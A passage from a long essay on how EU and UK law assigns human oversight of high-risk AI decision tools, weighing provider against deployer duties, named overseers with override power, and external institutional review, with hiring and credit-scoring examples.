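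Lazcoz and de Hert noticed that the Commission's 2021 proposal left out organisational oversight, because its concept of human oversight concentrated on the person who interprets an output and follows or changes it. Article 26(2) of the final Act partly fills this gap, but the deployer's duties are still less detailed than the provider's. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the monitoring duty in Article 26 as passive observation, plus suspension when a risk arises. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, but this does not clearly oblige them to set up their own complex oversight mechanisms. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, which builds on Lazcoz and de Hert's work, calls for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control is effective, and warns that oversight without such assessment could leave affected people worse off.

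Bank lending is an example of how much depends on the deployer. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Germany, reports on interviews with people involved in lending. A bank feeds scores from credit agencies into its own model, which marks each application green for approval, red for rejection or yellow for review. Risk analysts make the final decision on the yellow cases. Front-desk staff, who meet the applicants, can see the scores but have no power to decide when the signal is green or red.

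One adviser recalled parents on parental leave who seemed to have no chance of a mortgage until a caseworker agreed to process the application manually. The bank had made that exception possible, which no credit agency could have done. Most of the systems in the study used fixed if-then rules, so the study is weak evidence about AI, but a bank that adopted a learning system would still have to decide which staff may depart from its output.

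The same study supports the main objection to relying on deployers. Bank employees often lacked information on how the automated system worked, and some did not know whether it used rules or AI. No individual or institution had a complete view of the process. Even banks had these problems, although they have compliance departments and regulators that monitor them. A firm with thirty employees that buys a hiring tool has much less expertise and will probably have to accept the software company's standard terms.

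Bargaining power matters especially until the Act's high-risk duties apply. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that until late 2027 only a contract, if anything, determines whether the human fallback is real. A large bank can refuse to buy unless it gets test results and a right to audit. The small firm can ask for the same terms, but the software company loses little by refusing.

Providers can also lack information they need because a company further up the supply chain withholds it. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank on a hypothetical recruitment system. The system uses another company's general-purpose model to help extract information from CVs, score applicants and produce the shortlist. The system's provider is legally responsible for the whole, but the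 model's maker may keep secret the details that the provider needs. This makes it hard for the provider to gather evidence that the system complies and for the deployer to oversee it.

This weakens the assumption that the provider always understands its own product. A small software company that rents a model from a large AI developer may be unable to explain why the model prefers one CV to another. It can still run thousands of test CVs through the finished tool, compare the results for different groups, and switch to another model if the results are bad. An employer with one vacancy can't do this on any useful scale. But the employer's lack of technical information doesn't excuse allowing only sixteen seconds per CV, because it can see that this is too little without understanding the model.

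### Who controls the causes of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier test the division of duties on automation bias by asking whether the party with the legal duty to deal with the bias also controls its causes. They list factors from psychological research, including the overseer's state of mind and character, the system's design and working conditions. The provider clearly controls the system, its interface and the instructions. The deployer controls many of the individual, motivational, organisational and contextual factors. The table shows who controls each cause, with examples from hiring.

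| Cause of automation bias | Who can mainly influence it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychological state, such as tiredness | Deployer | Scheduling reviews early in the day, with breaks |
| Personal traits, such as conscientiousness | Deployer | Choosing a careful recruiter as overseer |
| Accountability for the outcome | Deployer | Asking recruiters to give reasons for their decisions |
| Training | Both | The provider explains the tool's typical errors; the employer gives recruiters time to practise |
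| Information presented | Provider | Showing the reasons for a score and how uncertain it is |
| Interface design | Provider | Hiding the score until the recruiter has read the CV |
| Workload | Deployer | Limiting the number of CVs per hour |
| Task complexity | Both | The provider simplifies the display; the employer narrows the criteria |
| Environmental constraints | Deployer | Providing a quiet place to work |
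| Social environment | Deployer | Making it acceptable to disagree with the tool |

The deployer has the main influence over six of the ten factors, so no provider could deal with automation bias alone. The count doesn't measure how strong each factor is, and a badly designed screen could easily do more damage than a noisy office.

The Act's wording does not match this. Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to enable awareness of automation bias, and Article 26(2), which covers the deployer's choice of overseer, does not mention it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 should help determine what competence, training and support an overseer needs under Article 26(2). A deployer would then have to enable awareness of automation bias to the extent that it controls the causes. They call this reading possible and plausible, so an employer cannot yet treat it as settled law.

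Awareness is also a narrow goal. If the employer halves the recruiter's workload, the recruiter may rely less on the tool without becoming more aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. An on-screen warning from the software company may make the recruiter fully aware of that tendency but leave them with the same sixteen seconds per CV. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat Article 14(4)(b) as a duty to notify and only add a warning. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

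US efforts to reduce racial and gender bias in the courts may suggest better ways to reduce automation bias. Researchers working on court bias have suggested adding prompts to the software that decision-makers use, slowing the pace of work, simplifying tasks, and keeping records that could reveal a pattern over time. A provider could build in the prompts and the records, but the pace depends on the employer. It is uncertain how well these ideas transfer, because psychologists understand automation bias mainly as a problem of attention, whereas racial and gender bias are social prejudices.

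Placing the duty on the provider alone could also lead recruiters to trust the tool too little. The Act names automation bias but not the opposite error, in which people reject a machine's output too readily. A provider that has to worry only about excessive trust has an incentive to design a tool that recruiters distrust. It might, for example, attach a warning to every high score. Recruiters would then turn down some good applicants whom the tool had ranked correctly. Those mistakes would harm the employer and deny the applicants interviews, while the provider could point to the warnings as proof of compliance.

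Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards should refer to the latest research on automation bias, and ideally require both providers and deployers to keep up with it. Testing a particular oversight arrangement by experiment would be the most rigorous measure, but they doubt that legislators would impose such a costly requirement on every high-risk system. A checklist verified by psychologists would be cheaper. An experiment would need both organisations. To measure how many errors recruiters catch, the software company could plant known errors in the rankings, but the employer would have to supply its own recruiters, working at their normal pace.

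### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar division of responsibility in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which arose from a dispute over a loan in Germany. The judgment is usually called SCHUFA, after the credit agency involved. SCHUFA is a private company that calculates the probability that a person will, for example, repay a loan. It assigns the person to a group with similar characteristics, assumes they will behave as the group has, and sends the resulting score to its business customers.

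A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the Court calls OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors it had used or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint, and she appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was already an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

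The Court held that "decision" in Article 22 is a broad concept that can include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The score's effects were significant because, on the Wiesbaden court's findings, a bank that received an insufficient score refused the loan "in almost all cases". The Court concluded that when a lender draws strongly on the score in this way, the credit agency makes an automated decision by calculating it.

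The Court was concerned about a gap in legal protection. People subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ this information, because it would not have decided anything. The lender might owe it but could not provide it, since lenders generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

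The judgment moves responsibility from the organisation that refuses the loan towards the one that produces the score. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, describes the duty to comply with Article 22 as falling on the credit agency "rather than just on the lender". The agency may calculate such scores only if one of the exceptions to Article 22 applies. Even if that exception is a national law, the safeguards must include the right to human intervention, so a credit agency in SCHUFA's position needs its own staff who can review a score. The Court left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid authorisation.

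The SCHUFA judgment matters to the choice between provider and deployer because the Court looked beyond the formal division of roles. SCHUFA said that its customers made the decisions, and each customer could have said that a member of its staff made them. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet its duties under Articles 14(4)(b) and 26(2) of the AI Act, with an overseer who is fully aware of automation bias, and the result could still be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

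The reasoning does not apply to every provider. SCHUFA processed OQ's data itself and sent out a finished score, while a software company that sells a hiring tool may never see the applicants' data, because the employer runs the tool. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a company that only supplies a system has no influence on how its customers process particular people's data, so it is not a joint controller with them unless they have made a specific arrangement. Without such an arrangement, the GDPR duties stay with the employer, even if only the software company could explain the ranking.

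The judgment also makes the agency's legal position depend on how its customers use its scores. In the lending process that HIIG describes, the agency's score is one input to the bank's own model. One bank might give it so much weight that a low score always produces a red signal, while another might send most such applicants to a risk analyst. The same score could then be an automated decision at the first bank but only evidence at the second. The agency would need to know each bank's practice to determine its own duties.

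### Information, control and shared duties

Both sides' arguments depend on what each organisation knows and what it can change. The software company knows, or can find out, how the tool treats different groups, and it can change the tool, but it does not see what recruiters do with the list. The employer can see and change what recruiters do, but often cannot tell why the tool ranked one applicant above another. The case for giving the duty to the provider is therefore strongest for faults that recur across customers, and the case for giving it to the deployer is strongest for harm that comes from workload, incentives or a lack of authority.

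Assigning the duty by blame is unreliable, because the provider and deployer can each point to the other or to the system's autonomy. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests the more practical approach of allocating liability according to each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. The ability to prevent harm is close to what the non-discrimination ground requires, and the resources to remedy it are part of what accountability requires. These two criteria can favour different parties. A software company with twelve employees may be the only party able to remove a bias from the tool, while its customer, a multinational, is the only one that could afford to compensate everyone the bias has harmed.

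If the two organisations share the duty, the law should make each responsible for the causes it controls. The software company would answer for the screen, the default threshold and any failings it knew about or should have found by testing. The employer would answer for the recruiter's time, training and authority. A general duty on both to "ensure effective oversight" would be less useful, because each could reasonably assume the other had dealt with the workload or the warning.

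The employer and the software company would also have to share information with each other. The employer needs error rates for different groups and a plain account of where the tool fails, and the software company needs to hear about overrides, complaints and shortlisting rates. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes three layers of oversight: design duties for the provider, duties of use for the deployer, and duties after the sale that feed experience from use back to the provider. Lazcoz and de Hert similarly suggest that deployers could share what their impact assessments reveal about whether people can effectively oversee the system. If hundreds of employers reported that their recruiters almost never departed from the ranking, the software company would have reason to suspect a problem with its screen.

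The applicant still needs someone to approach, and OQ's experience shows how two organisations can each leave the other to explain a decision. Under joint liability, a person who has been harmed can claim the whole sum from either party, and the two then settle the shares between themselves. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* recommends joint liability for systems that continue to learn from their users' data, because developer and deployer both shape what such a system does. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Colorado's new law covers discrimination claims over important decisions that automated technology has materially influenced, and it divides responsibility between developers and deployers by their relative fault. This is fair between the two organisations, but an applicant who had to prove each one's share would need evidence that neither may want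 to hand over.

Liability can give the provider a reason to release that evidence. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* proposes that developers should escape liability only if they have sufficiently disclosed the inputs to their systems. This rule would especially help the firm with thirty employees, which cannot negotiate for the software company's test results. If the company kept the results secret, it would remain liable for harm that the firm might have prevented had it seen them.

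## The case for a named person with power to override

The software company and the employer can divide the duty of oversight without anyone looking at an individual applicant's case. Companies mostly deal with applicants in bulk, through rules, budgets and software. The argument for a named overseer is that one identifiable person should consider each case, be free to override the system's result, and answer questions about it afterwards.

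Suppose an applicant ran her family's shop for two years while her father was ill, and the CV-ranking tool treats those years as a gap. An audit six months later might show that the tool marks such gaps too harshly, but by then someone else has the job. A recruiter who reads her CV when she applies can invite her to an interview. If the recruiter turns her down anyway, she can ask which facts counted against her. Without such a person, the employer could explain how its procedure works in general, but nobody could give her the reasons for her rejection, because nobody had considered her application.

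Naming someone also settles whose task it is. If five people in a hiring team can reopen a rejected application, each may suppose that another has checked it. One person can hold the duty, the control and the obligation to explain together, as the accountability ground requires, whereas large organisations often spread them over several departments. The employer can still pay the compensation, which gives the named recruiter some protection against becoming a moral crumple zone, M. C. Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

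### Doctors, judges and caseworkers

Several professions already work this way. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a medical system that produces a wrong diagnosis. If a trained clinician must review and confirm each diagnosis, the patient may avoid the wrong treatment, and someone can answer for the result if the clinician misses the error. Griesel and Matschak report in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (2025) that in 2021 the European Commission wanted a physician to make the final decision on whether and how to treat a patient, and ruled out AI as a stand-alone decision-maker in policing, migration and asylum.

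A judge hears both sides and signs a judgment that gives reasons, so a higher court can reverse it if it finds a mistake. A benefits caseworker has less freedom, but can call a claimant about a missing document before refusing the claim.

Doctors and judges have training and independence as well as a formal role. A doctor has trained for years and owes the patient a duty that does not depend on the hospital manager's wishes. A government can't normally dismiss a judge over an unwelcome ruling. A recruiter may have had only an afternoon's training and may report to a manager who wants the vacancy filled quickly. An employer that models its oversight on these professions therefore has to find substitutes for the training and independence that make the model work.

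Giving a named person the power to override also suits some decisions better than others. Griesel and Matschak discuss medical decisions that require so much speed or precision that human intervention may be neither possible nor desirable. Switching off a system that monitors a patient's vital signs during an operation could be fatal. Hiring is an easier case because an employer can nearly always wait a day.

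### Meaningful human control

The most developed philosophical account of what such a person needs came out of the debate on autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments called for "meaningful human control", the principle that people should keep control of, and moral responsibility for, decisions to use lethal force. The phrase became popular before anyone had a detailed theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to develop one that would also apply to civilian systems.

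Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough for control. A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. Another person may have many buttons but not know what the machine can and cannot do. They propose two necessary conditions for control, which they call tracking and tracing.

Under the tracking condition, a decision-making system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that matter to those reasons, so that its behaviour would change if the reasons or facts did. An image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies fails this condition. It gave good results only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would label a husky in the snow as a wolf.

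A CV-ranking tool can fail in the same way. If successful past employees had unbroken work records, the tool may have learned to reward those instead of the ability to do the job. An employer could test this by giving the tool the same CV twice, once with a year of maternity leave added. If the score falls, the tool is penalising the break in work.

The "system" in this account includes the human operators as well as the software. A recruiter who notices the maternity leave and disregards the lower score can therefore make the hiring process respond to the right reasons even when the tool does not. This is a good argument for a power to override, but a weaker one about discrimination, because a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions.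 An employer who deliberately used a ranking tool to keep out older applicants would satisfy them too. The employer would clearly be to blame, as accountability requires, but the applicants would be no better off.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to see that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving, where the driver can't control the car properly at the moment of the crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink.

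The same person should have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody has both kinds of understanding, so there is a responsibility gap. The same would happen in hiring if a developer knew that the tool misreads foreign degrees but expected recruiters to catch the mistakes, and a recruiter accepted that task but believed the tool reads degrees well.

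However, tracing may lead to someone other than the recruiter, such as a designer or the manager who set an impossible workload. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a person can be in control without being close to the outcome in time or space. They also say that users should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. A recruiter should therefore find out before accepting the role whether the software lets them reopen a rejection. If it does not, and the recruiter could not have known, responsibility moves to someone earlier in the chain.

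Meaningful human control therefore requires a responsible person somewhere in the system, but it does not require that person to read each CV. The reason for having someone do so has to come from the law or from individual justice, Binns's idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits.

### Four conditions, applied to the recruiter

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to reduce risk. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and the degree needed depends on the setting.

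Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. A mere observer lacks it, and so does a person with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or actions that others in the workplace ignore. The recruiter has causal power if moving an applicant onto the interview list leads to an interview. A "request review" button that sends a message to a manager who never opens it is a pseudo-option.

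Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it. The recruiter needs to know where the tool tends to fail and what each available action will do, and sometimes needs social or cultural knowledge, such as how careers work in another country. The recruiter does not need perfect knowledge. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) of the AI Act mentions interpreting a system's output but does not mention its input. This omission could matter a great deal in hiring. If the tool failed to extract a nursing qualification from a badly formatted CV, a recruiter who sees only the score and its explanation may never find out.

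A score can also distort what the recruiter notices. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant is likely to reoffend becomes more likely to agree, because the prediction draws attention to the evidence that fits it. Making people think about the case themselves before they decide seems to reduce this effect, although they like the system less.

Self-control, in this account, means that the recruiter can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Exhaustion or boredom can take this ability away. Sterz and colleagues imagine a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. A recruiter's mind may wander in a similar way by the two-hundredth CV of the day.

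Fitting intentions are aims that suit the role. A racist who oversees university admissions could have ample power, knowledge and self-control and use them to push down applicants of colour. A more ordinary problem is role conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must correct unfairness but must also invite only the best candidates. If the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager cannot do both. The recruiter in the CV-ranking example has the same problem, because the same person uses the tool and oversees it. The AI Act barely addresses this problem, since it regulates people's actions rather than their aims.

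Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility. This connects the two grounds of fairness, because the three conditions that make it fair to hold the recruiter responsible are also what the recruiter needs, along with good intentions, to correct discrimination. An employer who withholds any of the three therefore weakens its own case for blaming the recruiter.

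Time affects several of the conditions. Suppose a reviewer has 300 cases in an eight-hour day, which allows 96 seconds per case with no breaks. If the reviewer overrides the tool in 30 cases, and each override takes six minutes because the employer requires a written explanation, those cases take three hours and leave about 67 seconds for each of the other 270. Every override leaves less time for the remaining applicants, and the reviewer can finish fastest by agreeing with the tool.

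Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who expect to explain their decisions may pay closer attention, but that they may also leave a bad output alone if only an override requires a report. An employer could reduce this imbalance by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the person accepts the output.

### The legal test for meaningful intervention

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so data protection authorities have had to decide what counts as a real human decision. If any human click were enough, an employer could escape Article 22 by having someone press "confirm". The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has noted that the European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's national authorities agree on guidance, requires a reviewer with "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

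The ICO has built on this test. In 2019 it wrote that reviewers must also be confident that nobody will penalise them for an override, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). Where reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, the law may treat the decisions as solely automated. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, sets out five criteria. The person involved should:

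- review the decision early enough for the review to make a difference;
- be able to affect the result;
- be free, and have the necessary authority, to depart from what the system proposes;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The person should meet these criteria for every decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because they would leave decisions about some people unchecked. Designing the system doesn't count either, because design happens long before any decision about a particular individual. On this point the ICO's test is narrower than the tracing condition, which a designer can satisfy.

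Under this test, if the CV-ranking tool ranks 1,000 applicants and the recruiter reads only the top 50 CVs, the other 950 have probably received solely automated rejections. Sterz and colleagues suggest that software could pick out the obviously fair evaluations and leave the doubtful ones to the overseer. This may be a sensible way to find bias, but on the ICO's reading, applicants whose evaluations the software cleared would still have had no human involvement in their cases.

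The employer could instead let the tool reject people and offer a review to anyone who asks. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) calls this human intervention, distinct from human involvement before the decision. The reviewer must have the original data and must consider any new evidence from the applicant. The employer should also track how often reviewers change decisions, because frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. Review on request costs less, but it helps only those who ask, and an applicant who doesn't know that the tool misread her degree has little reason to ask. The ICO therefore also requires the organisation to explain each decision to the person concerned.

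This guidance is not yet final. In August, Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) described it as a draft, to be followed by a statutory code that courts will have to take into account. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed the guidance as forthcoming.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority published a draft for comment in March 2025, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which drew on Article 14 of the AI Act to explain what human involvement is for. The final guidance followed on 23 July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, it covers organisations in all sectors and calls on assessors to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human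 intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025) reports that the draft advised organisations to record how often assessors reject the output, plant errors to see whether assessors catch them, and avoid shifting responsibility for the whole process onto the assessor.

### Clear rules for individual review: the passenger-data judgment

The Court of Justice considered a reviewer's work in more detail in *Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19), its 2022 judgment on air passengers' booking data. Under an EU directive, airlines send this data to national units, which automatically compare it with databases and fixed criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The comparison yields only probabilities, so an officer must review each match before the authorities act on it. According to European Commission figures that the Court cited, these reviews found that at least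 five out of six people whom the automated check flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches.

The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. States must give the reviewing officers clear and precise rules, including objective criteria for deciding whether a match concerns a possible suspect and whether the automated check was free of discrimination. The officers must also document their work so that others can check it. Since the directive requires criteria fixed in advance, the Court ruled out self-learning systems that change the criteria without human intervention. It was concerned that nobody might be able to explain why such a system had flagged a passenger, who would then struggle to challenge the result.

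Such rules limit discretion but also protect it. An officer who clears a passenger, or a recruiter who invites a low-ranked applicant, can point to a written criterion if a superior objects.

A passenger screening system may harm the passengers it flags, but they get a human review. Applicants whom a hiring tool ranks low may get none, so an employer that wanted to give them the same protection would have to direct human review to the rejections.

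### Would two people be better than one?

A second person might catch an error that one named person misses. Article 14(5) of the AI Act applies this idea to remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

An invented example shows how much the rule could achieve. A face-matching system produces 1,000 wrong matches, and each checker misses 20% of errors. The first checker therefore wrongly confirms 200 matches. The chance that an error gets past both people is:

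P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the checkers' mistakes are independent, the second misses 20% of the remaining 200, so 40 wrong matches remain, or 4% of the original 1,000. If both make the same mistakes, the second checker confirms all 200 and the rate stays at 20%. If the second checker misses half of what the first missed, 100 remain, or 10%.

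Independence between the two checkers is hard to achieve. Both may see the same blurred photograph with the same high similarity score beside it, and both may have had the same training. If both find it hard to tell apart faces from an ethnic group they seldom meet, the errors they both miss will fall mostly on that group. The second check could then reduce the total number of errors while doing little about discrimination.

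The final Act requires the checks to be done "separately", which the 2021 proposal did not. This addresses one cause of shared mistakes, a second checker copying the first. Both checkers can still be misled by the same photograph or the same score. A deployer that took the rule seriously would hide the score from at least one checker, choose people with different experience, and include known mismatches among the cases to measure how often both checkers miss them.

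A second check also increases the number of correct matches that are rejected. If each checker wrongly rejects 10% of correct matches, again independently, the pair will reject 19% of them, because a match needs both approvals. This is a reasonable trade-off when a mistaken match could lead to someone's arrest. But the exemption for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum can remove the second checker where a mistake may deprive someone of their liberty. Griesel and Matschak, writing about the draft Act, expected the rule to have a small scope, partly because the Act allows real-time biometric identification only in narrow exceptions.

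The two-person rule does more for accountability. Under Article 12(3) of the Act, the logs of remote biometric identification systems must identify the people who verified a match, so a court can find out whom to question. An employer must assign someone to oversee a CV-ranking tool, but the Act doesn't require the tool's logs to show who was overseeing it on the day an applicant was rejected.

### The objection that the conditions are seldom met

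A sceptic can accept this account of a good overseer but doubt that many exist. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports the regulator's finding that many employers probably rely on solely automated decisions in recruitment, with fewer safeguards than the law requires. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge the irony, noted by critics, that organisations often buy these systems to overcome human failings and then appoint fallible humans to oversee them.

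The conditions can also work against each other. A fuller explanation of each score improves the recruiter's knowledge but takes longer to read. Experienced recruiters know more about careers, but they may also have the strongest interest in filling vacancies quickly. An employer may well meet two or three of the conditions and still have an overseer who changes nothing.

The best reply is that the employer should fix most of these failures, because it controls the recruiter's workload and authority. It can train recruiters on the tool's real mistakes, as Sterz and colleagues recommend, and stop judging them on speed alone. On this view, the four conditions list what an employer must supply before it can say that a person oversees the tool. It could then test whether it has succeeded by planting errors, as the Dutch regulator suggested.

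Only experiments can show whether a well-supported recruiter will actually reduce discrimination. Giving each of the 300 applicants in the invented example a ten-minute review would take 50 hours, or more than six working days. Some employers will find this too expensive, but using a token reviewer is also risky. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links a fine of €825 million on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22. An employer that won't pay for the 50 hours can shorten the list of cases by other lawful means, or treat its rejections as automated and comply with the rules for those, but it should not tell applicants that a person decided.

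## The case for oversight from outside the operating organisation

An employer that tests its recruiters with planted errors also decides what to do about a bad result. It bought the CV-ranking tool to save the time that careful review would take, so it has a reason not to check too closely. The software company wants to keep selling the tool. A recruiter could complain that sixteen seconds per CV is too little, but the complaint would go to the manager who set the pace. All three have an interest in the tool or depend on someone who does, which is the argument for making someone outside both organisations the main check. That could be a regulator, an independent auditor, an equality body (a public body that promotes equal treatment and supports victims of discrimination), workers' representatives or the applicants themselves.

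### Green's case against relying on the overseer

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, studied 41 policy documents on how people should oversee algorithms that governments use. They comprised 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about disputed risk assessments in US criminal justice and child welfare. By human oversight, Green means a person's judgment at the moment the algorithm produces a result, which is narrower than the AI Act's meaning. The documents take three approaches:

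- Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.
- Fourteen stress that a person keeps discretion. For example, the maker of COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, encouraged staff to override the score where appropriate.
- Seven require "meaningful" human input. Washington State requires it for important government decisions that involve facial recognition.

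Green first argues that people cannot do what these policies call for. Discretion does little good if people use it badly, and Green cites behavioural studies in which they often follow wrong advice and reject good advice. Green, too, warns of token reviewers and of reviews that help only those who ask. Under the policies that call for meaningful input, a reviewer should have authority, understand the system and weigh all the relevant information, but none of these policies gives a standard for judging whether a particular arrangement is meaningful. The ICO's five draft criteria now partly answer that complaint, but they describe the position a reviewer should be in, and an employer could meet all five without showing that its reviews improve any decisions.

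Green also sees a paradox in the task itself. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own. Matthias raises a similar objection to having an expert check every diagnosis. The objection is weaker where the overseer has information that the system lacks, such as why an applicant left work for two years.

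The second charge is that requiring human oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing if they used their own discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. The tool can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so judges have no reason to use it if it may not change any. The court worried about the tool's errors and about due process, but in Green's view a judge's discretion could not fix either problem.

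The same requirement can shift blame down to the staff. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. The three companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, and the chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and police data showed that officers used it almost exclusively to investigate Black suspects. Green considers the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers, because they chose to introduce a system known to perform poorly on Black faces.

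In hiring, a software company could similarly advertise its ranking as more objective than a recruiter and then, after a complaint, point out that a recruiter made the decision. Green found that the Austrian employment service did this, praising its algorithm's precision but describing it to critics as a mere "second opinion".

The second charge would hold even if overseers did their job well. A careful officer can catch false matches, but that does not settle whether the police should be scanning faces at all. Green argues that good oversight would even make such a system harder to oppose, because the agency could point to its quality control.

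### Evidence and public approval before use

Green's alternative is "institutional oversight", a process that an agency would have to complete before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. In the first stage, the agency writes a report justifying the algorithm. It must show that the use does not cross a "red line" that would rule it out however accurate the system is. It must then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green considers an algorithm trustworthy if it has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness for the task, and if its code, training data and development are open to examination. The tests should be stricter when the stakes are higher.

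| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm involved only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People alone decide |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, entirely or mainly | People decide, with the algorithm involved only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

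Shortlisting applicants requires considerable discretion, so the CV-ranking tool belongs in the right-hand column. Even if the tool passed every test, recruiters would decide without it unless research showed that it improved their decisions.

The report must therefore contain evidence of how people and the algorithm work together. Green proposes experiments with members of the public first, because they are quick and cheap, and then with practitioners in a laboratory. For the ranking tool, forty recruiters might assess the same hundred CVs, twenty with the tool and twenty without. If the recruiters who had the tool missed more good candidates, or selected women at a lower rate for no good reason, the employer should not use it. An agency that goes ahead must keep monitoring the system, for instance by checking whether staff override it more often for one racial group than another.

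In the second stage, the public or a democratically accountable body reviews the report, and the agency may not use the algorithm until it has approval. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments that want surveillance technology to publish a report on its uses and effects. The council discusses the report at an open meeting, and councillors vote. State and federal agencies could adapt the US "notice-and-comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and explains how the final rule responds to them. Courts often check whether the agency has done so.

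Green would reverse the burden of proof by presuming that human oversight does not work until the agency shows that it does. Managers who introduced a system without that evidence would find it harder to blame staff for failing to catch its errors. Green would still hold staff responsible, but only for what anyone could reasonably have expected of them.

Another remedy is to remove the overseer's discretion. Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and so ignore an AI system's advice just when it would help most. Himmelreich therefore recommends that decision-makers who know this about themselves commit in advance to following the system. This might reduce errors if the system is good, but someone must first establish that it is good and fair to each group, which would require much the same evidence as Green asks for.

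Green's scheme also has two weaknesses. First, it is designed for governments, and a private employer has no city council to vote on its hiring software. A works council or regulator could decide instead, but a law would have to give it that power. Second, the agency writes the report itself. Councillors who receive 200 pages of test results may approve them uncritically, as a tired recruiter might approve a ranking, so someone needs to check the reviewers too.

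### Laux's institutionalised distrust

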